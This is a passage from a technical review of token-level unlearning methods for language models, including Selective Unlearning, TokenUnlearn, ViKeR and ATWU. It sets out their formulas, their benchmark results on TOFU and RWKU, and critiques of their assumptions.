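On TOFU's 10% split, the original method failed the forget-quality test. The revised versions had the best forget quality of any method tested, and they kept utility high without using retain data. Using a single replacement name came closer to the retrained model than averaging over many names did. Averaging spreads probability across many answers, such as the different birthplaces of twenty people, while a retrained model often makes a confident wrong guess. However, when asked about 100 real people, the model trained on averaged predictions answered over 90% of the questions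 by indicating that the information was unavailable, although nobody had trained it to refuse. A developer who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong birthplace may therefore choose averaging, even though the result resembles the retrained model less.

### Two assistant models

The idea of scoring each token with a second model also appears in ordinary training. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, wanted to skip tokens that teach a model nothing useful. They trained a reference model on a small, high-quality collection and computed the excess loss of every token in a larger one:

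$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_t) = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{reference}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

A high score means that the reference model predicts the token well and the model in training doesn't yet. Both models predict a random string poorly, so it scores near zero. Lin and colleagues trained only on the tokens with the highest scores. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on the top 60% of tokens averaged 38.1% accuracy on mathematics tasks, compared with 21.6% when trained on all of them.

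For unlearning, the roles reverse. The tokens of interest are those that a model familiar with the forget set predicts better than one that isn't. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, which cites *Rho-1* as its inspiration, calls its version Selective Unlearning. It trains two assistants on different parts of the data and compares the probabilities $p^1$ and $p^2$ that they give each token. With one assistant trained on everything and the other on the retain set, the rule is

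$$w_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |p^1(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - p^2(x_t\mid x_{<t})| > \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method applies gradient ascent to the selected tokens and two neighbours on each side, and trains normally on the retain set. Wan and colleagues also tried two other pairs of assistants. In the first, one assistant is trained only on the retain set and the other only on the forget set, and a large gap again marks a target. In the second, one is trained on all the data and the other only on the forget set, and a *small* gap marks a target.

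The next table applies all three rules to the Montenegro answer. It uses made-up probabilities for assistants fine-tuned from a model that already knows English.

| | "her" | "respectable" | "Wait" | "Opt" | "ometrist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained on the retain set | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Trained on the forget set | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
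| Gap, everything and retain | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Gap, retain and forget | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Gap, everything and forget | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two gaps sensibly exclude "her" and the end of "Optometrist", although the added neighbours would include "ometrist" again. They don't separate "Wait" from "respectable", since a threshold of 0.8 selects both and 0.9 selects neither. The model has memorised the wording of the answer as well as its facts, and a comparison of models picks up everything that came from the document. This is correct by the counterfactual definition, but a developer who wants to remove only the professions would consider it a mistake.

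The last gap doesn't identify the target tokens. Both assistant models were trained on the forget set and can predict ordinary English, so their predictions match on every token in the example. A rule that selects tokens with small gaps would therefore select all of them.

Wan and colleagues chose that pair for their neural assistants on TOFU, with a threshold of 0.9. Both assistants were Mistral-7B models trained for ten epochs. For a token not to be selected, one assistant would have to give it a probability of at least 0.9 and the other at most 0.1, which should be rare. The neural version may therefore be close to uniform gradient ascent on TOFU. A figure by Yüce and colleagues supports this, showing that their run of Selective Unlearning with neural assistants puts substantial weight on structural words as well as targets.

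Wan and colleagues' other assistants are n-gram models, which predict a token from counts of short sequences. On TOFU, they used three-token sequences and compared a model trained on the whole collection with one trained on the retain set, again with a threshold of 0.9. The larger model takes up only 20 megabytes, but it uses just the two previous tokens, so its prediction of "Opt" depends only on "was an". If "was an" occurs 200 times in the whole collection and "Opt" follows four times, the probability is 0.02. The probability from the retain set would be about as low, so the rule would miss the profession. The gap can be large only if the two previous tokens appear together almost only in the forget set, as the first two pieces of an invented author's name might. With plain counts, this version would mostly mark names that the answers repeat from the questions.

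### Selective Unlearning's results on TOFU

Wan and colleagues tested both versions on the 10% split. The forget column gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the original ones. The other columns give truth-ratio scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Forget overlap | Retained authors | World facts | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
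| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| NPO + penalty for changed predictions | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Selective Unlearning, neural | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

On the retain set, the neural version of Selective Unlearning ties with NPO plus retain training at 0.48, and the n-gram version scores below both NPO variants that protect retained data, although the paper concludes that Selective Unlearning preserves the most on this set. Gradient ascent with retain training beats both versions on world facts and real authors.

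That method is also the fairest comparison, because it differs from Selective Unlearning only in applying the forget loss to every token. Compared with it, selection raised the score on retained authors from 0.39 to 0.44 or 0.48 and lowered the score on world facts from 0.73 to 0.62 or 0.57. The lower score on world facts may not be a loss, though. Unlearning invented authors can't teach a model facts about the world, so the rise from 0.55 before unlearning to 0.73 reflects shifted probabilities rather than new knowledge. If the aim is to leave the model as it was, the neural version's 0.57 is better than 0.73, and the 0.54 of NPO with the penalty is better still.

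The forget scores are hard to interpret too. A retrained model's fluent answer would share many words with the original, so an overlap near zero means that unlearning removed ordinary wording as well as the facts. When asked for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's full name, the n-gram version repeated the letter S, and the neural version produced a fragment of Cyrillic text. Both still answered questions about retained authors fluently, so Selective Unlearning confined the damage to the forget questions, but it didn't preserve ordinary language in the answers to them.

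Assistants also take compute to train. N-gram models need almost none, but the neural version requires fine-tuning two more models with seven billion parameters each. On TOFU, an assistant trained on the retain set alone is practically a retrained model, and a developer who has one could use it directly.

Outside such benchmarks, nobody can train an assistant model on the whole retain set, because it includes nearly everything the original model was trained on. An assistant trained on a sample would assign low probability to many harmless facts and mark them as targets. An assistant built from a public model would miss targets in famous material. Its training data probably included text about Harry Potter, so it would assign "Hogwarts" a high probability and fail to mark it.

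### Masking the question

Wu and Zhou avoid assistants by changing the input. Their method, TokenUnlearn, scores each answer token by how far its log-probability moves when a parser masks the nouns in the question:

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mask}}_t = \left|\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x},y_{<t})\right|$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the masked question. The method adds the entropy $H_t$ of the prediction, the signal that Koh and colleagues use alone, after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1 within the answer:

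$$\phi_t = 0.7\,\bar{\Delta}^{\mathrm{mask}}_t + 0.3\,\bar{H}_t$$

The hard version applies the forget loss to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The soft version gives every token a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_t/0.5}$. Because the scores $\phi_t$ lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most 7.4 times the smallest.

The table shows scores for part of the Montenegro answer, using invented probabilities. The answer omits the author's name in the first case and opens with "Carmen Montenegro" in the second, as the real answer does. The scores are calculated as if the tokens shown were the whole answer.

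| | "Carmen" | "her" | "worked" | "Opt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, full question | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Entropy | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| **Answer without the name** | | | | |
| Probability, nouns masked | – | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Shift in log-probability | – | 0.02 | 0.13 | 4.60 |
| Score $\phi$ | – | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| **Answer with the name** | | | | |
| Probability, nouns masked | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
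| Shift in log-probability | 4.60 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Score $\phi$ | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The first case shows why the method is appealing. The model has memorised "Opt", so entropy alone would rank it far below "worked", but masking the question reveals how much the prediction of "Opt" depends on it. The score fails in the second case because TokenUnlearn masks the question but not the earlier part of the answer, which already identifies whose father this is before the model predicts "Opt". The large shift happens at "Carmen", which only repeats the question.

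Both predictions come from the same model, which was trained on the forget set, although Wu and Zhou describe the comparison as one with and without access to that set. The difference between the predictions therefore shows only how much the answer depends on the question. Hiding "capital" and "Australia" in a question about the capital of Australia would make "Canberra" much less likely, even though the model could have learned the answer from thousands of other documents. The score can't distinguish facts learned from the forget document from facts the model would have learned anyway. Some of the shift may also come from the unusual prompt, since questions with missing nouns are rare in most language models' training data.

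The method needs no retain data or extra training to choose tokens, only one extra run of the model per example.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou also offer a theoretical reason to train on fewer tokens. They split each token's gradient $g_t$ into a part that lies in the directions that remove the target knowledge and a part at right angles to them. The first part is signal and the second is noise. For an answer of $T$ tokens with weights $w_t$, they prove that

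$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\text{noise}\right\|^2 \le \big(1+\rho(T-1)\big)\sum_{t} w_t^2\ \mathbb{E}\left\|\text{noise}_t\right\|^2$$

where $\rho$ limits how strongly the noise of different tokens is correlated. If every token is equally noisy, keeping 20% of them cuts this bound by 80%. The expected signal stays the same as long as the selection includes every target token, because they assume that the other tokens contribute none on average. They conclude that the ratio of signal to noise improves roughly in proportion to $T/|K|$, where $|K|$ is the number of target tokens. For an answer with 30 tokens and six targets, that would be about a factor of five.

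The conclusion depends on the average gradients of target tokens and other tokens being at right angles, which is doubtful for a common word like "Waiter". The argument compares only upper limits on the noise, and a smaller upper limit for one method doesn't prove that its actual noise is lower. The benefit also requires the selected tokens to include the targets. To connect this with masking, Wu and Zhou assume that hiding the nouns mainly affects target tokens, but this assumption fails when an answer repeats the name.

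### TokenUnlearn's results on TOFU

Wu and Zhou added the hard selection to four forget losses on the 10% split. One of them, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random vector instead of lowering token probabilities. The table gives the Llama-2-7B results for all tokens first, then for the top 20%. The last column is the negative logarithm of forget quality, so lower is better.

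| Forget loss | Extraction strength, retain | Extraction strength, forget | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 → 0.63 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.24 → 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 1.49 → 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 1.53 → 1.05 |

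All 48 comparisons showed an improvement, including those on Phi-1.5 and Qwen-3-8B. Soft weights were slightly less reliable, failing to improve two results. The gain was smallest for weighted gradient ascent, which already limits how strongly it unlearns.

The impressively consistent results don't show that masking selects the right tokens. Neither Wu and Zhou nor Wan and colleagues report a run with the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Applying the loss to a fifth of the tokens reduces its total effect on the model, which by itself could protect retained answers. Forgetting an ordinary word like "worked" can also lower extraction strength.

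In tests of the settings, selecting 20% of the tokens worked better than selecting 10% or 60%. As entropy's share of the score varied from 10% to 60%, extraction strength on the retain set stayed between about 0.65 and 0.69. If the mix hardly matters, masking may add little to entropy, but the tests didn't include either signal alone, so that question remains open.

The baseline results also differ from those in other work. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, NPO passed the forget-quality test and weighted gradient ascent failed it, while Wu and Zhou found the reverse on the same model and split. Differences in training settings can evidently affect results more than the choice of tokens does.

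### Swapping the picture

Models that take images as well as text offer a cleaner way to remove the knowledge from the input. Suppose a model has learned that the person in a certain photograph was born in Copenhagen. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, replace the photograph with pictures of unrelated celebrities and ask the same question. Their method, ViKeR, averages the original model's predictions over $k$ such pictures $I'_j$:

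$$\hat{R}_t(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid I'_j, x, y_{<t})$$

This average estimates what the model should predict after ideal unlearning. Words like "was born in" keep a probability near 1 whoever is in the picture, while the probability of the first tokens of "Copenhagen" spreads over other cities. The last token, "hagen", counts as ordinary given the tokens before it, as "ometrist" does after "Opt". The answer calls its subject "this person", so the earlier words don't reveal who it is, whereas in TOFU the repeated name does. Five pictures were enough for stable results.

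ViKeR doesn't turn the average into a mask. It adds a penalty to gradient ascent for moving away from $\hat{R}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ViKeR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} + \lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{R}_t\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

If the current probability of the correct token is $p$ and its estimated ideal is $r$, the push on its logit is

$$(1-p) + \lambda(p-r)$$

For an ordinary token with $r = 1$, this is $(1-\lambda)(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the push is 0.005. For a memorised target with $r = 0$ and the same $p$, it is 0.505, about a hundred times as strong. The penalty therefore gives memorised targets the strong initial push that gradient ascent lacks. But the push on ordinary tokens never reaches zero unless $\lambda$ is 1, so extended training can still lower their probabilities.

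Cai and colleagues tested ViKeR on LLaVA-7B with MLLMU, a benchmark about invented people with photographs. No method had access to retain data. They measured forgetting by accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten, and the ideal is the score of a model that never learned about them. They measured retention by the word overlap between the model's answers about other invented people and the correct answers. All figures are percentages.

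| | Forget accuracy, 10% task | Retention, 10% task | Forget accuracy, 15% task | Retention, 15% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the people | 25.2 | – | 28.0 | – |
| Before unlearning | – | 49.7 | – | 50.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.3 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Training to prefer "I don't know" | 36.9 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 5.2 |
| ViKeR | 30.4 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 52.7 |

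On the 15% task, ViKeR came close to the ideal accuracy and kept everything it was supposed to, while gradient ascent made the model unusable. On the 10% task, ViKeR was only slightly better than NPO and lost a third of the retained overlap. Oddly, ViKeR did less harm when it had more people to forget. All the methods shared the same training settings, which were clearly too aggressive for gradient ascent and NPO on the 15% task, so ViKeR's lead there may not be as large against better-tuned versions of those methods.

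To isolate the effect of the swapped pictures, Cai and colleagues kept the penalty but computed $\hat{R}$ from the original photograph, which pulls the model back towards the answer it should forget. On the 10% task, retention fell from 32.4 to 28.2, and forget accuracy came slightly closer to the ideal, at 26.7. Retention under gradient ascent without any penalty was 20.6. So most of the improvement in retention over gradient ascent came from keeping the model near its old predictions, and the rest came from the swapped pictures.

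## Choosing tokens by their conflict with the retain data

Comparing predictions with and without the target knowledge identifies tokens that depend on it, but doesn't measure how much suppressing them harms performance on the retain data. Other methods use the retain set to estimate this harm. Suppressing the phrase "her mother worked as a" is harmful because retained biographies use it too, while hardly any retained text relies on predicting "Optometrist" after a question about Carmen Montenegro. A developer can estimate the harm from gradients before unlearning starts, or train the token weights together with the model.

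### Contrasting gradients

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $-\log p$ for one token of a forget document. A small step of gradient ascent on that token moves the parameters by $\eta g_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the step raises the average loss on the forget set by $\eta\, g_t\cdot \bar g_f$ and the average loss on the retain set by $\eta\, g_t\cdot \bar g_r$, where $\bar g_f$ and $\bar g_r$ are the average gradients on the two sets. A good target has a large first product and a small second one, so a natural score is the difference:

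$$s_t = g_t\cdot(\bar g_f - \bar g_r)$$

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses a more elaborate contrast of this kind to find toxic tokens in training data. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. The documents with the most influence on toxic output often contain punctuation and words like "the", which are unrelated to toxicity, so the method subtracts the general influence of common language. It then scores each token separately. A proxy model with up to 7.5 times fewer parameters can compute usable scores up to 19 times faster.

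A short paper on span-level unlearning at ACL 2026 adapts this score by contrasting gradients from the forget set with gradients from the retain set. The method uses high-scoring tokens as anchors and grows a span around each one. This helps when the score picks out only part of a fact, but the span may also include text that a model should still be able to write. For example, a span grown from "Opt" may take in "ometrist" and "was an".

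Scores based on raw gradients have two weaknesses when computed before unlearning. First, memorised tokens such as "Opt" start with very small gradients. Second, the average gradient on the training data is normally close to zero when training ends. On TOFU, the model has been trained on both the forget and retain sets, so $\bar g_f$ and $\bar g_r$ may both be small and noisy. Rescaling the gradients would help with the first weakness but not the second.

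A developer can also use the conflict between gradients to protect retained knowledge without choosing any tokens. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) keeps the whole forget loss and reshapes each update so that it doesn't oppose the retain gradient. On WMDP's biology questions, ordinary training with SimNPO and a retain loss kept 44.6% of the original model's MMLU performance. PCGrad, an existing technique for reconciling gradients, raised this to 94.0%, and the paper's own method, SAGO, raised it to 96.0%, with comparable forgetting.

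### Retain conflict and the recovery theorem

Yüce and colleagues define the cost of suppressing tokens without relying on small steps. Let $R(\theta)$ be the total retain loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_i(\theta)$ the forget loss of token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value that loss can take. The retain conflict of a set $A$ of forget tokens is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\Big[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\big)\Big]$$

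The difference $R(\theta) - R^*$ is the damage to retained text, and the sum is the amount of forgetting still to do. The conflict is small if a single model can suppress every token in $A$ and still perform near its best on the retain set. Adding a token to $A$ can't lower the conflict, because no term in the sum is negative.

This definition needs a forget loss with a lowest value, such as the saturated loss $p^\beta\log p$, whose minimum is $-1/(e\beta)$.

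The theorem assumes that the forget tokens divide into a set of targets $F$ and a set of ordinary tokens $S$, and that for some $\varepsilon\ge 0$ and $\delta>0$,

$$\kappa(F)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(\{i\})\ge\varepsilon+\delta\ \text{ for every } i\in S$$

Computing the conflict of every token would require a separate optimisation of the whole model for each one. Yüce and colleagues avoid this by choosing the model and a hard mask together, with a fixed budget of tokens:

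$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,w)\quad\text{with } w_i\in\{0,1\} \text{ and } \sum_i w_i=\rho N$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the forget set, and $\rho$ is the share that the mask must select. If $\rho^*$ is the true share of targets, the theorem states that for any best solution $\hat w$,

$$\{i:\hat w_i=1\}\subseteq F \ \text{ if } \rho\le\rho^*, \qquad \{i:\hat w_i=1\}=F \ \text{ if } \rho=\rho^*$$

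A budget that is too small selects only targets but misses some, while the right budget selects all the targets and nothing else.

The proof is short. For a mask that selects a set $A$ of $m=\rho N$ tokens, the lowest achievable loss is

$$R^* + m\,\ell_{\min} + \kappa(A)$$

The first two terms are the same for every set of $m$ tokens, so the best set is the one with the least conflict. A set of only targets has a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, while a set with any ordinary token has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$, so the best set contains only targets.

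Suppose four tokens of the Montenegro answer have conflicts of 0.01 for "Opt", 0.03 for "Wait", 0.30 for "worked" and 0.60 for "her", and that "Opt" and "Wait" together have a conflict of 0.04. With a budget of two tokens, the selection is "Opt" and "Wait", the two professions, because every other pair has a conflict of at least 0.30. With a budget of one, the selection is only "Opt", so the mother's profession is not unlearned. With a budget of three, the selection must include an ordinary word, "worked" or "her".

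Without a budget, selecting every token is always an optimal solution, though a useless one. The saturated loss is never positive, so giving a token more weight never raises the total.

The separation assumption is stronger than it looks because it requires all the targets together to have less conflict than one ordinary token. If each of the 400 answers in TOFU's 10% split had five target tokens, the combined conflict of all 2,000 would have to be smaller than that of a single "her". A model at its best on the retain set already has a forget loss of zero or less on "her", so that token's conflict is at most $1/(e\beta)$. The limit on the targets' combined conflict therefore stays the same however many documents a developer adds to the forget set.

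The assumption is also harder to satisfy for a very flexible model, which could suppress even "her" with almost no harm to its performance on the retain data. Yüce and colleagues don't test the assumption directly, just as Wu and Zhou don't directly test theirs about gradients. A method may still work when the assumption fails, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

### Training the weights with the model

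Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU) turns this into a practical method. It doesn't store a separate weight for each token. It computes the weights with a linear scorer, which takes the model's hidden state $h_t$ at a token (the list of numbers that represents the token in context) and multiplies it by a trained vector $u$:

$$w_t = \sigma(u\cdot h_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot h_t}}$$

The vector starts at zero, so every token starts with a weight of 1/2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scorer has only 4,096 parameters. The full training loss is

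$$\alpha R(\theta) + \gamma\sum_t w_t\,p_t^{\beta w_t}\log p_t + \lambda_H\sum_t H(w_t) + \lambda_\rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_t w_t-\rho\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ balance retaining and forgetting. The entropy penalty uses $H(w)=-w\log w-(1-w)\log(1-w)$, which is highest at 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes the soft weights towards a hard mask. The budget penalty pulls the average weight towards $\rho$.

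Yüce and colleagues prove that if both penalties are strong enough and each token has its own free weight, the best solutions are the same as with a hard mask and an exact budget. The proof doesn't cover the shared scorer or the penalties they use in training. The required strengths grow steeply with the size of the forget set, whereas they set $\lambda_H$ to 1 and $\lambda_\rho$ to 15 in their experiments.

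Training alternates between the model and the scorer:

1. Keep the scorer fixed and update the model for several steps on the retain loss and the weighted forget loss. The gradient treats the weights as constants.
2. Freeze the model and update the scorer on the weighted forget loss and the penalties.
3. Repeat with the new weights.

The retain loss doesn't depend on $u$, so it affects the scorer only through the model. Suppose the forget loss lowers the probabilities of both "her" and "Opt". The retained biographies raise the probability of "her" again, while little in the retain set restores "Opt" in this context. The two tokens then have different probabilities and hidden states, and the scorer can learn from these differences.

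An experiment with separately trained scorers supports this account. When Yüce and colleagues trained a scorer on the original TOFU model, with the same objective and no labels, it failed to find the target spans. The model predicted almost every token with near certainty, so the $\log p$ values were close to zero and barely distinguished one token from another. A scorer trained with the same objective on a model that had learned only the retain set highlighted the name "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" in an answer where the name was the target.

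This second result makes ATWU look similar to the methods that compare predictions with and without the target knowledge. The scorer uses the predictions of the model being unlearned, which becomes more like a model that was never trained on the forget documents. The theorem defines a target by how much unlearning it harms performance on retained text, but the scorer may be learning which tokens such a model would predict poorly.

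A linear scorer can separate target tokens from other tokens. When Yüce and colleagues trained one directly on the GPT labels from Zhou and colleagues, it did this well after about a fifth of one pass over the 10% split. ATWU's own weights, learned without labels, reached an average AUC of 0.75 against the same labels.

The trained scorer also gave high weights to "Michael", "Phelps" and "swimming" in an answer about the real Olympic swimmer, which was not in its training data. Yüce and colleagues take this as evidence that the scorer transfers to new text. It also suggests that the scorer has learned to recognise words that answer a question, whether or not the model should forget them. Unlearning should preserve general knowledge such as Phelps's sport. ATWU applies the weights only to forget documents, so the mistake does no harm there, but a developer couldn't use the scorer to identify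 which documents contain unwanted facts.

### What the scorer needs in order to work

Further tests on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split varied the training procedure. The net score is again forgetting minus damage to retained knowledge. The tests used an earlier version of the code, in which standard ATWU scored 66.6, compared with 78.1 in the final version.

| Change to ATWU | Net score |
|---|---|
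| None: scorer updated every 5 model steps | 66.6 |
| Scorer updated every 10 steps | 63.4 |
| Scorer updated every step | 31.1 |
| Scorer and model updated jointly | 35.4 |
| Budget penalty removed | 45.3 |
| Entropy penalty removed | 65.4 |
| Scorer trained on the original model, then frozen | 26.1 |
| Scorer trained on the original model, then updated further | 24.7 |
| Finished scorer from an earlier run, frozen | 71.6 |

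The budget penalty mattered far more than the entropy penalty. The net score was between 45 and 50 in all four combinations of settings without the budget penalty, and between 61 and 67 in all four with it. This fits the theory, since the budget penalty is the only term in the loss that forces the scorer to leave tokens out.

The best result came from training the scorer first, then keeping it fixed while a fresh copy of the model unlearned. The scorer therefore doesn't need constant adjustment, but it has to have been trained on a partly unlearned model at some point. A developer could run ATWU once to obtain the weights and again to use them, which would take about twice the compute.

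### Results on TOFU and RWKU

Yüce and colleagues tested the final version on Llama-3.1-8B with TOFU's 10% split, and on Phi-3-Mini with ten public figures from RWKU. The table gives the percentage of judged knowledge lost on forgotten and retained material, and the net score. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations, and JensUn replaces both the forget and retain losses with measures of distance between predictions.

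| Method | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, retained | TOFU, net | RWKU, forgotten | RWKU, retained | RWKU, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 81.9 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
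| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | – | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |

ATWU has the highest net score on both benchmarks. JensUn scored higher than RMU on TOFU, but Yüce and colleagues name RMU as the runner-up because JensUn ruined the model's writing. When answers to general instructions were compared with the original model's, JensUn scored 11% and ATWU scored 58%, where 50% means equal quality. ATWU's net score is 5.8 points higher than RMU's, but RMU damaged retained knowledge less, and it doesn't select tokens.

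The comparison with weighted gradient ascent is more informative about the choice of tokens, because that method also has a saturating weight but no learned scorer. ATWU scored 29.6 points higher on TOFU but only 6.8 higher on RWKU. The forget documents in RWKU are paragraphs about a person, but its test uses questions, so the model has to forget a fact in a form it wasn't trained on, and better token weights don't help with that.

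The learned weights also improved results with other forget losses on RWKU. The net score rose from 0.0 to 6.4 for direct preference optimization (DPO), from 8.5 to 18.9 for NPO, and from 22.1 to 37.8 for SimNPO. DPO's actual gain is larger than 6.4 points because the net score counts any negative result as zero, and without the weights DPO lost more of the retained knowledge (17.0%) than of the forget knowledge (12.3%). Even with the weights, none of the three came close to weighted gradient ascent, so the choice of forget loss mattered more here than the choice of tokens.

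ATWU lost its advantage on small forget sets. On TOFU's 1% split, it scored 50.0 with the 8B model, against 70.6 for DPO, and 29.5 with the 1B model, against 72.2. This split has only 40 question-answer pairs, so ten passes in batches of 32 amount to fewer than 20 model updates, and a scorer updated after every fifth step would change only a few times. This is a serious practical limit because single deletion requests are often this small. Reusing a scorer from a larger forget set might help, since the frozen scorer worked well, but Yüce and colleagues don't report testing this.

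Every final result comes from a single run. ATWU's net score on the 1B model rose by 11.5 points between the older and newer versions of the code, about twice its lead over RMU or weighted gradient ascent on RWKU. Its large gains over most other methods on TOFU are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller leads could change with a different random seed or more tuning. ATWU's settings on TOFU are all round numbers, such as 0.5, 3 and 7, while the automated search gave the other methods values like 0.79 and 2.14. This suggests that someone chose at least some of ATWU's settings by hand.

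### Where practice departs from the theorem

A developer has to guess $\rho$, because the true share of targets is unknown without labels. Reasonable guesses vary widely, since Cong and colleagues' annotators marked several times as much text in a typical answer as the two professions take up in the Montenegro answer. The budget applies to the forget set as a whole, so a document full of private details can receive more of it than one with a single secret. Yüce and colleagues don't state which value of $\rho$ they used or test how it affects the results.

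The forget loss in ATWU differs from the theorem's too. The theorem only multiplies the saturated loss by the weight, while ATWU also puts the weight in the exponent, as $p^{\beta w}$. On the 1B model, the learned weights scored 58.5 with the theorem's loss and 78.1 with ATWU's.

The published exponent is also hard to reconcile with the formula. On TOFU, $\beta$ is 7, so the loss of a token with a weight of 1 is lowest at $p=e^{-1/7}\approx 0.87$. A model that reached this minimum would still state most of the facts, but the 8B model lost 95% of them. This could be because the weights of target tokens stay well below 1, which moves the minimum to a lower probability. Alternatively, the program may treat $p^{\beta w}$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, as weighted gradient ascent does. In that case, training doesn't minimise the loss in the formula, and the theorem only loosely supports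 the method.

### Dependence on the retain set

Retain conflict measures damage only to the texts in the retain set. If a developer unlearned Carmen Montenegro's biography with a retain set of computer code, suppressing "her mother worked as a" would cause almost no conflict, so the phrase would qualify as a target. The task is easier on TOFU because answers about the retained authors follow the same templates as answers about the forgotten authors, so ordinary phrases in the forget set have close matches in the retain set.

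Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that making models forget particular people or things most harmed their answers to questions with a similar sentence structure to the forget questions. Using these similar questions as the retain set protected performance on them and did as well as or better than other retain sets on the rest of the data. A developer using retain conflict should therefore look for retained texts that share the forget documents' wording, as well as texts on related subjects.

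Related subjects need protection too. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used NPO to make a Llama model forget Steve Jobs's medical history. Accuracy fell from 52% to 32% on the retained questions closest to this topic, but stayed at 78% on the most distant group. *BLUR* (2025) found that common unlearning methods also do poorly on retained knowledge when one query covers both forgotten and retained facts. A retain set that keeps the two apart would give the scorer little information about such cases.

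RWKU doesn't supply a retain set, so Yüce and colleagues used texts about ten other public figures. The benchmark tests the model on facts related to the people it was made to forget. With ATWU, the model lost 22.7% of this neighbouring knowledge, compared with 3.5% of the retained knowledge on TOFU. The models and forget documents also differ between the two benchmarks, but part of the gap is probably because the RWKU retain set didn't cover the neighbouring facts.

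A broad collection of texts may be a reasonable substitute when nobody knows which knowledge is at risk. *CLUE* (2025), which selects parts of the network to change rather than selecting tokens, compared retain sets on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The model's general usefulness was the same whether the retain set contained data from seven specific tasks or the general exam MMLU, but accuracy on MMLU itself was higher when the retain set included MMLU. For ATWU, a broader retain set would also change which tokens count as targets, since a word that causes no conflict with ten biographies may cause some conflict with a thousand.

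## What is done to the chosen tokens and to the rest

After choosing the target tokens, a developer still has to choose between a hard mask and a soft weight, decide how much of each span to suppress and what to do with the ordinary tokens, and pick a forget loss. Most forget losses don't specify what the model should output in place of a forgotten fact.

### Hard masks and soft weights

Yang and colleagues compared hard masks with soft weights computed from the same token probabilities. One mask selected a fixed share of the tokens in each answer, starting with the least probable, as a hard version of the importance weight $(1-p)^\beta$. Another started with the most probable tokens, corresponding to the saturation weight $p^\beta$, and a third picked tokens at random. On TOFU, hard masks could improve on equal weights, but the soft weights did better.

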